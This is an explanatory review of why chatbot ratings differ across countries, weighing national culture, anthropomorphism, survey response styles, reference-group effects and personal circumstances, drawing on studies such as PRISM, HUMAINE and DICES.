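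Mediation analysis alone also cannot show that the mediator causes anything. The figures in the invented example could arise even if anthropomorphism had no effect on enjoyment. Suppose people in country A want company 0.5 points more on average, and each extra point of this wish adds one point to both anthropomorphism and expected enjoyment. If this wish accounts for half of the variation in anthropomorphism within each country and unrelated causes account for the rest, the analysis produces the same figures as before. It attributes half of the gap in expected enjoyment to anthropomorphism, although the wish for company causes all of it.

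This is a realistic worry. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people with a stronger desire for social connection anthropomorphized their chatbot more. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites earlier research in which lonely people were more likely to anthropomorphize. Adjusting for the wish for company would solve the problem in this example, but researchers can only adjust for causes they have thought of and measured well.

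The effect could also run the other way. People who look forward to talking to chatbots may come to see them as more human, and an analysis with the two variables swapped would fit the same data equally well. Folk and colleagues acknowledge that they measured everything at a single point in time, and suggest that anthropomorphism and use may reinforce each other. An experiment that changed how human a chatbot seemed and then compared people's attitudes would give much better evidence of cause.

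### Religion, history and exposure to robots

In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) use religion and history to explain why people in East Asia may be readier to see technology as human. They argue that early societies in both East and West probably held animistic beliefs, in which spirits inhabit animals, objects and natural forces. Shinto and Buddhism continued to emphasize that humans live alongside such spirits. Medieval Christians ranked humans above animals, plants and rocks, and later Western thinkers kept humans at the centre even as religion declined.

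On this account, machines fit easily into a worldview in which many things have a spirit, whereas Westerners see them as outsiders and, as they become more capable, as rivals. The old beliefs can shape people's attitudes even if they no longer hold them. Yam and colleagues compare this with research in China, where people from historically rice-growing and wheat-growing regions still differ in how they think. Popular culture may also pass the attitudes on. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, robots who help people, while American audiences know the Terminator as a killer robot.

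Folk and colleagues' results only partly support this account. In Canada, students of East Asian and European descent differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not significantly in animistic beliefs. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese adults scored higher on animism than Americans. But in at least one analysis that also included anthropomorphism of technology, animism did not significantly account for the gap in attitudes.

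Yam and colleagues also consider exposure, since East Asia has many robots and familiarity may reduce anxiety. In one study they describe, Japanese students who had seen a real robot had less negative attitudes to robots than those who had not. In another, Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did, which the researchers attributed to Germans having less experience with them.

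But familiarity can also disappoint people, as they learn what robots cannot do. In one study, Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons, although the Japanese had seen and used robots more. In another, Japanese and European participants had similar attitudes to robots, and the Japanese had less personal contact with them, despite seeing more of them on television and in comics. Yam and colleagues admit that most of the mechanisms they propose remain untested.

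Folk and colleagues tested exposure, but with only one question about advanced technology in daily life. Chinese participants reported more exposure than Americans, but Japanese participants did not. Exposure therefore poorly explains why Japanese and American participants differed in how much they expected to enjoy chatbots.

### From imagined chatbots to real ones

Neither Ge and colleagues nor Folk and colleagues measured ratings of chatbot responses. Ge and colleagues asked about a hypothetical ideal AI, and none of their scenarios described a chatbot. Folk and colleagues asked about conversations the participants had never had and about another person's attachment. Their participants did read an exchange, but they answered questions about how they felt about the relationship, not how good the replies were.

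Folk and colleagues avoided live conversations because ChatGPT is unavailable in China and because a chatbot whose Japanese was worse than its English could have created a false cultural difference. Still, people may misjudge what they will enjoy. A strong wish for connection could even lower people's ratings of a real chatbot if they hoped for warmth and found its replies mechanical.

Some evidence comes closer to actual behaviour. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play games for money and compared them with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study. In the Trust game, a player whose partner had already cooperated could share the points equally (70 each) or take 100 and leave the partner with nothing. With an AI partner, 56% of players in Japan shared, compared with 34% in the United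 States. With a human partner, 66% shared in Japan and 75% in the United States, a difference that was not statistically significant.

If Japanese participants had simply been more cooperative, they should have shared more with humans as well. They also reported more guilt after exploiting the AI, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. This fits the idea that people in Japan treat machines more like people. The difference between the countries was less clear in the other game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players choose at once. Karpus and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they mention language, economic conditions and concern for reputation as possibilities. The AI in their games did not talk to participants.

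*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about one million posts written between 2017 and 2023 on Twitter in the United States and Weibo in China. Such posts concern products that people have used or at least heard of. Chinese users more often treated conversational agents as a source of pleasure, and described those with a voice or a physical body as warmer and more competent. Americans focused more on function and had more mixed feelings. In both countries, posts that portrayed agents as warm tended to be positive.

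Japan departs from the Chinese pattern. *Cross-cultural Differences in Information Processing of Chatbot Journalism* (2022) compared people's views of chatbot news services and found that Japanese users put more weight on functional qualities than Americans did. Americans also appeared more likely to anthropomorphize the chatbots. A shared East Asian tradition does not easily explain this, because Shinto is a Japanese religion and Japan should be the clearest case of that tradition's influence.

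### Where the two views predict different results

Individualism may affect chatbot ratings partly through anthropomorphism. *How Culture Shapes Consumer Responses to Anthropomorphic Products* reports a field study and three experiments on collectivism and humanlike products. In the field study, South Koreans were more likely than British people to click on an advertisement for a water bottle with eyes and a mouth, but not on one for a plain bottle. Collectivism had a similar effect when the researchers compared ethnic groups within the United States, measured it as a personal trait, or encouraged collectivist thinking in an experiment. They reason that collectivists value company more and so benefit more from a product that feels like company.

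That research concerns how much people like a humanlike product, while Folk and colleagues measured how readily people see technology as human. Both findings could hold for chatbots. People in one country might see a chatbot as more human for religious reasons, and people in another might value whatever human qualities they see in it because they are collectivists.

The views differ most clearly about Japan, which has one of the highest uncertainty avoidance scores of any country, far above the United States. On the Hofstede view, Japanese people should be more uneasy than Americans about an unpredictable program, but if animism matters more, they should be less uneasy. Folk and colleagues' Japanese participants did feel more unnerved than the Americans, but this was also true when the exchange was between two humans, so chatbots did not cause the difference. The Japanese participants also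 had more favourable expectations of chatbot conversation, which fits the animism account better.

Collectivist countries outside East Asia would provide another test. If individualism is what matters, people in Mexico or Nigeria should react to chatbots much as people in China do. An explanation based on Shinto and Buddhism gives no reason to expect this. Neither Ge and colleagues nor Folk and colleagues surveyed anyone in Latin America or Africa. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' live chats, however, people in Mexico and Nigeria found the chatbot more humanlike than people in Japan and South Korea did.

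The most direct test would be to measure personal cultural values and anthropomorphism in the same people. If individualism causes a gap between countries, most of the gap should disappear when we compare people with equally individualist values. If readiness to see technology as human has separate causes, the gap should largely remain in that comparison but shrink when we compare people who anthropomorphize equally. Ge and colleagues measured neither individualism nor anthropomorphism, and Folk and colleagues did not include individualism in their analyses.

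Mueller, Kelleher and Ibuki compared both kinds of explanation in experiments with 290 consumers in the United States and 221 in Japan. Participants dealt with an online agent, either a human or a chatbot, and rated both the agent and its messages. Their attitudes were more favourable when they perceived the agent as more human, but the predicted effects of individualism and collectivism did not appear. These results favour anthropomorphism as an influence on ratings, but it would explain a gap between the two countries only if people in one of them saw the same agent as more human or gave more weight to its humanness.

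## The case that rating gaps come from how people use scales

In some countries people give higher ratings to almost everything. So if people in Brazil give a chatbot a 4 and people in Japan give it a 3, the Brazilians may not think more highly of it, though the explanations so far assume they do.

### Habits of answering

Response styles include acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements whatever they are about, and disacquiescence, a tendency to disagree with them. Extreme responding means favouring the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding means favouring the middle.

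Acquiescence raises a chatbot's average rating on any scale where agreement counts in its favour. The effects of extreme and midpoint responding depend on what people think of the chatbot. If most people think it is good, extreme responders give it 5s and midpoint responders give it 3s, so the midpoint responders seem harder to please. If most people think it is bad, the midpoint responders seem more generous.

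*Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas) reviews why people answer in these ways. People with lower incomes and, in most studies, less education agree more and choose the ends of the scale more often. Both habits are more common in telephone surveys, and people who answer in a second language stay closer to the middle. Two national samples can therefore differ in response style because of who took part and how they were surveyed, even if national culture has no effect.

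Acquiescence can also inflate correlations, including the one between how humanlike people find a chatbot and how much they trust it. In one data set that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe, concern about health correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism, though the two have no obvious connection. When the researchers controlled for response style, the correlation fell to 0.02. The correlation between concern about health and concern about quality, which is easier to explain, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

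### Countries that rate everything highly

*When Difference Doesn't Mean Different* (Moss, 2026) compares customer surveys from the research company Ipsos. In 2016 data on supermarkets, banking and cars, 78% to 83% of customers in Puerto Rico gave a score of at least 8 out of 10, depending on the sector. In Japan, 27% to 61% did. Service may well differ between the two places, but it would be odd if Japanese companies were so much worse in all three sectors.

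Newer Ipsos data suggest that response style could have contributed to the gap in chatbot ratings described at the start. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found high ratings of humanlikeness in countries including Indonesia, India, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. In the Ipsos data, all five also rank above the United States, Germany, South Korea and Japan on two questions unrelated to chatbots: how close people feel to brands and how proud employees are of their company.

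The pattern has exceptions. Brazil ranks below the United States and Germany when customers say how likely they are to recommend a company. Agreement also depends on the question. Indonesians were the most likely to agree that women's main role is to be good mothers and wives, but among the least likely to agree that the economy is rigged in favour of the rich. A fixed habit of agreeing would have raised both figures. Moss also acknowledges that customers' expectations differ between markets and are hard to separate from response style.

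### Response styles follow Hofstede's dimensions

Response styles are related to cultural dimensions, so they can bias a comparison of countries towards a particular explanation as well as add noise.

Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, analyzed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 countries. Extreme responding was more common where power distance and masculinity were high. Acquiescence was less common where individualism, uncertainty avoidance, power distance or masculinity was high. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues report in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* that the analysis of acquiescence covered only ten of the countries. It used a strict measure, counting how often people agreed with both of two statements with opposite meanings.

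*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarizes Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries. Acquiescence and a preference for the positive end of the scale increased with collectivism, power distance and uncertainty avoidance. People in southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more than people in northern and western Europe. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint answers.

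Both studies link acquiescence to collectivism, but they disagree about uncertainty avoidance. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of seven international surveys, each covering at least 34 countries, which also found more acquiescence in collectivist societies and in those that valued uncertainty avoidance. Countries' levels of acquiescence correlated across six of the surveys, typically at between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the questions and samples differed. Acquiescence is therefore fairly stable, at least when people answer similar kinds of questions.

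Suppose that across countries individualism correlates at −0.6 with acquiescence, and acquiescence correlates at 0.7 with a chatbot's average rating. Suppose also that individualism has nothing to do with what people think of the chatbot. The correlation between individualism and ratings will still be

−0.6 × 0.7 = −0.42

A researcher can't tell from the −0.42 alone whether individualists are less impressed by chatbots. To find out, they would need to measure acquiescence with questions about unrelated subjects and compare chatbot ratings across countries where acquiescence is similar.

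This is a serious problem for the evidence from app reviews, where people in individualist countries gave ratings about 0.18 stars lower. Differences in acquiescence could produce such a small gap even if everyone had the same opinion of the apps. The Twitter posts about ChatGPT are harder to explain this way because users wrote sentences rather than choosing numbers, but the same politeness could have softened their language. For uncertainty avoidance, response style doesn't predict even the direction of a gap, because the studies contradict each other.

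The subtraction in Hofstede's formulas cancels out acquiescence but not extreme responding. If everyone in the invented Country A from the first section moved their answers 20% further from the middle of the scale, the differences between the averages would grow by 20%. Country A's individualism sum would rise from 45.5 to 54.6, although nobody's priorities had changed.

Researchers cannot measure each country's response style once and subtract it from every later study. Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences between countries changed with question format. Smith and colleagues found something similar in 55 cultural groups across 33 nations. On agreement scales, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour harmony, similarity and openness to influence. When people instead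 rated how similar they were to others described in short portraits, it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' scale ran from "machine-like" to "humanlike", so respondents had no statement to agree with. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues argue in *Rating versus ranking* (2009) that labelling the ends of a scale with opposite words reduces acquiescence because the "right" answer is less obvious. Acquiescence is therefore a weaker explanation for that gap than it would be for a gap in trust ratings on an agreement scale. Extreme and midpoint responding could still have contributed.

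### Judging by local standards

People may also use a scale in the same way but judge themselves against different standards, because they compare themselves with those around them. This is called the reference-group effect. Suppose men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another. A man of 5 feet 9 inches in the first country may agree that he is tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 inches in the second may disagree. A questionnaire would then rank the shorter man as taller.

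In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), Heine, Lehman and colleagues raised concerns about measures of individualism and collectivism. They found 76 published comparisons of East Asians and North Americans. Only 42 went in the expected direction, not significantly more than the 38 expected by chance. Yet when 14 academics who specialized in Japan judged the 23 statements in a standard questionnaire, for each statement most agreed with the expected difference.

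Heine and colleagues then recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each participant answered the questionnaire three times: in its usual form, compared with most Japanese people, and compared with most North Americans. If Canadians are more independent and Japanese people more interdependent, Canadians should score higher on one half of the questionnaire and Japanese people on the other. In the usual form, this pattern accounted for only 3% of the variation and was not quite significant. It accounted for 31% when participants compared themselves with people from the other country. When they compared themselves with their compatriots, the pattern reversed, perhaps because living abroad had made them unlike other people at home.

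The participants could have been repeating stereotypes about Japan and Canada. Another analysis used only the ordinary questionnaire. Canadians of Asian descent scored higher on interdependence and lower on independence than those of European descent, as expected. But when Heine and colleagues compared both groups of Canadians together with 551 people in Japan, the Canadians scored higher on both measures. The expected pattern was clearer between groups living in the same country, who probably had similar standards in mind.

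This casts doubt on comparisons of personal cultural values between countries, but much less on comparisons within one. The same problem may also affect chatbot ratings. Someone whose bank always answers the phone might rate a customer-service chatbot lower than someone who usually waits an hour, even if both find its answers equally clear. If they are rating clarity, that gap comes from scale use and distorts the comparison, but if they are rating their satisfaction, it reflects a real difference in opinion.

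Researchers disagree about how strong the reference-group effect is. Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, reasoned that if people compare themselves only with their compatriots, their ratings of their own social status should be unrelated to national wealth. But in two large international surveys, people in richer countries rated their status higher. Kusano and Jami conclude that a label such as "upper class" means the same everywhere and that researchers can take national differences more at face value. However, people generally have some idea of whether their country is rich. They probably know much less about how independent they are by world standards, or how good people elsewhere expect a chatbot to be.

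There is less reason to trust national averages of self-rated conscientiousness. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that these averages did not correlate with the behaviour and demographic characteristics that should predict conscientiousness, although people's perceptions of national character did. The paper attributes this to the reference-group effect. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* suggests that response styles may be partly responsible for the puzzling country rankings, and both explanations could be true.

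### What standardization removes

One common remedy is within-person standardization. For each rating, researchers subtract the person's own average and divide by the standard deviation of that person's ratings:

standardized rating = (rating − person's mean) / person's standard deviation

Three invented people rate the same four chatbot responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
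|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.50 | 1.66 |
| Person B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.83 |
| Person C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 0.83 |

A and B rank the responses in the same order, but A uses more of the scale. After standardization, both have ratings of −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. This correction is fair if A merely prefers extreme numbers.

C's standardized ratings are the same as B's, even if C really did like every response a point more. Everybody's standardized ratings average zero, so each country's average is zero too. Standardization can therefore show whether people in two countries prefer different responses, but not whether people in one country like the chatbot more.

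Standardization also requires many ratings on varied subjects. If a participant answers five questions about trust in one chatbot, a high average could reflect either a habit of giving high ratings or a great deal of trust. For this reason, Harzing and colleagues advise against standardization when a questionnaire covers only a few subjects.

Researchers can preserve real differences in the average by writing some statements in reverse, so that participants rate both "I trust this chatbot" and "I am wary of this chatbot" from 1 to 5. The score is then

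trust score = (trust + 6 − wariness) / 2

If acquiescence adds half a point to both answers, the additions cancel out and a real difference in trust remains. This cancellation does not correct for extreme or midpoint responding, but a forced choice avoids both.

### The AI-generated music study

Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste–sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, applied standardization to ratings of AI output. They played short pieces of music to 140 people in Japan, 104 in Argentina and 117 in Italy. An AI model had generated the music from prompts for sweet, sour, bitter and salty tastes. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well twelve words, such as "sweet", "happy" and "cold", described the music.

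The researchers computed two response-style indices for each person. The acquiescence index was the average of the person's 36 ratings, and the extreme-response index was the share of those ratings that were 1 or 5.

| | Japan | Argentina | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence index | 2.69 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Extreme-response index | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

With the original ratings, the overall difference between countries had the largest test statistic of any effect, and its effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.069. With standardized ratings, the effect size fell below 0.001. Spanio and colleagues conclude that most of the difference in rating levels came from how people used the scale.

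But standardization sets everyone's average to zero, so the difference would have disappeared even if Japanese listeners really had heard more sweetness, sadness and anger in the music. The acquiescence index can't show whether they did either, because it is simply the average rating.

Japan's high index is also surprising, given that Harzing found less acquiescence there than in any other country. Midpoint responding may partly explain this. Most of the words did not fit most of the music, so ratings were typically low, and people who avoid the ends of the scale would choose 2 or 3 where others choose 1. The share of ratings at the ends of the scale was 22 percentage points lower among Japanese participants than among Argentines. If all of those ratings would have been 1s, changing them to 2s would raise the average by 0.22, and changing them to 3s would raise it by 0.44. The gap was 0.71,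 so avoiding the ends could explain a good part of it but probably not all.

After standardization, the countries still differed in which words they applied to the music (an effect size of 0.028, compared with 0.026 before), and in how this varied with the taste in the prompt (0.018, compared with 0.016). Italians tended to hear rough-sounding pieces as sour, Argentines heard them as bitter, and Japanese listeners heard them as both. A habit of choosing high, low or middling numbers cannot explain this pattern, but translation might, since "sour" and "bitter" may have different associations in Italian, Spanish and Japanese.

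### Whether a questionnaire works the same way everywhere

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Researchers usually test it with a model in which each answer depends on an underlying opinion:

answer = intercept + loading × opinion + error

The intercept is the answer expected when the opinion is zero, and the loading is how much the answer rises with each extra point of opinion. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) sets out three levels of invariance:

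- Configural: the same questions belong together in each group.
- Metric: the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare relationships, such as the link between humanlikeness and trust.
- Scalar: the intercepts are equal as well, so researchers can compare averages.

Suppose a question about trust has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, but an intercept of 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. People with the same underlying opinion, 2.5, will answer 3 in the first country and 3.5 in the second. Researchers can still compare how trust relates to other opinions in the two countries, but they can't compare the average answers.

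To test each level, researchers force the loadings or intercepts to be equal across groups and see how much worse the model fits. A common rule is that CFI, a measure of fit that equals 1 when the fit is perfect, should not fall by more than 0.01. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) applied such tests to a questionnaire about support for military AI in nine countries. In the version that treated support as a single opinion, equal loadings lowered CFI by only 0.002, but equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.015. The paper therefore warns that some differences between the national averages may come from the questionnaire.

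Passing the test does not rule out acquiescence. If people in one country score every question half a point higher, and all the questions have similar loadings, the model can attribute the extra half point to a more favourable opinion, and the intercepts will appear equal. Unless some of the statements are reversed, the test is better at detecting a problem with one or two questions, such as a bad translation, than a shift across all of them.

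Researchers who develop questionnaires about chatbots often test for invariance between groups other than nationalities. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* reports invariance between genders for a measure of trust in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version* reports invariance between frequent and infrequent users for questionnaires about attitudes to these models. Neither result shows whether a 4 means the same in China as in Germany. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) compared nationalities, but its questionnaire was about problematic use of generative AI, not the quality of responses.

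The labels on a scale can differ in strength between languages. Harzing and colleagues cite research that measured the intensity of "good" and "very good" at 74 and 87 in English, and of their Japanese equivalents at 91 and 101. A Japanese participant who picks "good" may therefore be expressing more approval than an American who picks "very good", and Japan's average would look too low.

Giving everyone the questionnaire in English is a poor solution because it can hide real differences. In a study of 3,679 students in 16 countries, Harzing and colleagues found smaller differences between countries with English questionnaires than with ones in the students' native languages. People gave fewer extreme and midpoint answers on a seven-point scale than on a five-point one, but Harzing notes that the longer scale did very little to reduce national differences in agreeing and disagreeing.

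### Response style as part of culture

Some researchers object to treating response style as an error to remove, because they see it as an expression of culture. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who value harmony may agree with questionnaire statements for the same reason they avoid contradicting others. If so, individualism shapes chatbot ratings even when it doesn't affect what people privately think of the chatbot.

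A middling rating can also accurately report a mixed opinion. *Cultural Differences in Response Styles* examined dialectical thinking, which includes accepting that something can be both good and bad. This thinking statistically accounted for cultural differences in how much people favoured moderate answers and expressed ambivalence. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful but unsettling may choose the midpoint because no other rating fits, and adjusting that rating up or down would misrepresent their opinion.

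Smith and colleagues argue that researchers should always estimate response styles, but that whether to remove them depends on the research question. A sociologist who studies how people express approval should leave them in. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot serves Japanese customers worse than Brazilian ones needs to separate politeness and caution from dissatisfaction, and ratings alone may not be enough. If Japanese customers who give a 3 return to the chatbot as often as Brazilians who give a 4, the lower rating probably reflects response style. If the Japanese customers stop using it sooner, the company has a reason to take the lower rating seriously.

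## The case that personal and local circumstances explain more than national culture

Even if everyone used rating scales the same way, samples from two countries with the same national values could rate a chatbot differently because of personal and local circumstances.

### How circumstances produce a gap

The simplest cause is a difference in who takes part. Suppose that in each of two countries, people under 35 give a chatbot 70 points out of 100 on average and older people give it 60. If 80% of the participants in the first country are under 35, its average is

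0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68

If only 40% of participants in the second country are under 35, its average rating is 64. The 4-point gap between the countries disappears once researchers give each age group the same weight in both. Such age imbalances are likely when researchers recruit from online panels, which may attract mostly students in one country and office workers in another.

Experience with AI can affect ratings, since a fluent answer may impress a beginner more than a daily user. Income affects which version of a chatbot people can afford. People who trust their government may also trust the chatbots it regulates.

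Ratings can also differ because the answers differ. Most chatbots learn from far more English text than Turkish text, so someone who writes in Turkish may get a worse answer, and a lower rating would then be accurate. A chatbot that gives good recipes but evasive answers about politics will also get lower ratings wherever people ask more about politics.

### The PRISM dataset

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 AI models in late 2023. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they aimed for samples of 300 that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to keep the number of participants similar across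 world regions. Everyone took part in English.

Participants first described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, each instructed to use no more than 50 words, answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software hid the score (1 to 100) so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

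Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat the others in the same person's ratings, so national generosity could not change the rankings. The researchers used conversations from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type, and found three sources of difference:

- Region: compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa.
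- Topic: Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.
- Individuals: random samples of 100 people disagreed so much that the top ten models were hard to separate.

The differences between random samples make the regional results less certain. Only about 900 participants came from outside the British and American samples, and they were spread across several continents. Mistral 7B's seven-place rise among African participants may therefore be partly due to which Africans happened to take part.

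People in the same country also disagreed. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared with three others. Preferences differed even among people who asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Longer answers raised scores and refusals lowered them, but these and other stylistic features accounted for only 6% of the variation in scores.

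### How much a person's country adds

A regional shift in rankings does not show how well a person's country predicts their ratings. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, studied this for judgements of safety and offensiveness in eight data sets, including PRISM. They placed each rater in a cultural zone, a group of countries with similar histories and similar positions on the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. These value scales, drawn from the international World Values Survey, run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values.

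Their basic model was

rating = overall average + rater's tendency + item's tendency + error

A rater's tendency is how strict or lenient they are compared with others. Adding cultural zone to the model reduced the variance of these tendencies by about 5% on average. Age, gender and ethnicity together also reduced it by about 5%, so they did not explain more than cultural zone did. If tendencies had a standard deviation of 10 points, knowing a rater's zone would reduce it only to about 9.7 points.

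An effect of this size can still matter for averages. In the same example, the zones' averages would typically lie about 2 points from the overall average, and two zones on opposite sides could differ by 4 or 5 points. So most of the variation can lie within countries even if culture causes the whole gap between them.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person's country helps predict which response they will prefer. The researchers further trained two existing reward models on PRISM preferences from one country at a time, and counted how often each model correctly predicted the preferences of other people from that country. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

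| Correct predictions (%) | Older model, general | Older model, fitted to country | Newer model, general | Newer model, fitted to country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
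| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Fitting to a country produced about 36 more correct predictions per thousand with the older model, but three more with the newer one. Oh and colleagues designed a training method to give less weight to unusual preferences, but it raised the newer model's average only to 63.0%.

Even the larger gain may have little to do with nationality. A model trained on Chilean preferences also learns about PRISM's short answers and controversial subjects, and the main comparisons do not include a model trained on the same amount of PRISM data from other countries. The test groups were also small, since a country with 40 participants would contribute only about six people.

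If people in different countries wanted very different things, a chatbot trained on everyone's ratings should suit nobody very well. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- a generic chatbot;
- a chatbot trained on all PRISM participants' ratings together;
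- a chatbot trained on the same ratings, with an extra component fitted to each participant;
- a generic chatbot that received a written description of the participant, based on demographic details and in some cases past preferences.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the chatbot trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above the generic one and the individually fitted chatbot 5.8 points above it, so fitting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. They rated the chatbot with the written description 3.6 points below the generic one, largely because its answers were shorter.

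Kirk and colleagues did not tailor a chatbot to any country, so their experiment did not measure how much nationality adds. But a person's past ratings should reflect any national tastes they have, and those ratings added little. Nationality could still add more than that, because a national model could learn from many more ratings than one person provides. Participants may also have returned to their old topics, in which case training on everyone's ratings could already have suited them well.

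The share of these same people who used AI daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, yet 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an ideal AI in 2023 still reflected their preferences. More experience apparently did little to change what they wanted, though it may have changed how impressive they found a given answer.

### Why people prefer one response to another

Cultural explanations assume that values affect which responses people like. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined this in PRISM conversations about values and controversial subjects, where values should matter most. They used an AI model to classify the reasons participants gave in their written feedback. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of the feedback, factual accuracy in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4%, and agreement with the participant's values in only 11.4%.

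Participants also did not mention values steadily more often as the values in the two responses grew further apart. They mentioned values 5.7% of the time for the most similar quarter of pairs, 15.5% and 13.9% for the middle two quarters, and 10.4% for the most different quarter. But people may not notice when their values influence them. Someone who calls advice to put family first "helpful" may do so because they already believe it, so the overall figure of 11.4% probably understates how often values affect ratings.

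Yao and colleagues also built their own data set, Re3Culture, with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants answered psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard questionnaire about ten basic values and ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations. Their questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A national average is unlikely to predict a person's priorities better than that person's own answers, especially since demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures did.

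Yao and colleagues found that people's priorities were most alike when they shared both a culture and a topic. Knowing someone's country therefore helps predict their priorities, but even within one culture, priorities differed more when the topic changed. The researchers did not test whether country predicts ratings of chatbot responses.

### Age, gender and recruitment

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study run by Prolific in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 AI models. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked the better one or declared a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium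 ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Response style is an unlikely explanation, since participants chose between models instead of scoring them. But Petrova and colleagues compared age with ethnicity and politics, not with country, so their results don't show whether age matters more than national culture. Both countries also score high on individualism. The researchers did not recruit by income or education, and PRISM's background questions covered education and employment but not income. Income is therefore poorly tested as an alternative explanation, even though individualist countries tend to be rich.

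For one of the two collections in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 173 raters in the United States and India to judge a chatbot's replies for harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The replies came from 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe responses. Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone and demographic traits each improved the prediction of these ratings.

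In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) analyzed 96 of these raters, recruited through two platforms. The table shows the typical number of safety questions, out of 24, on which two raters from the same group disagreed about a conversation. These figures are calculated from the published distances between raters' answers.

| | First platform | Second platform |
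|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| India | 1.6 | 2.9 |

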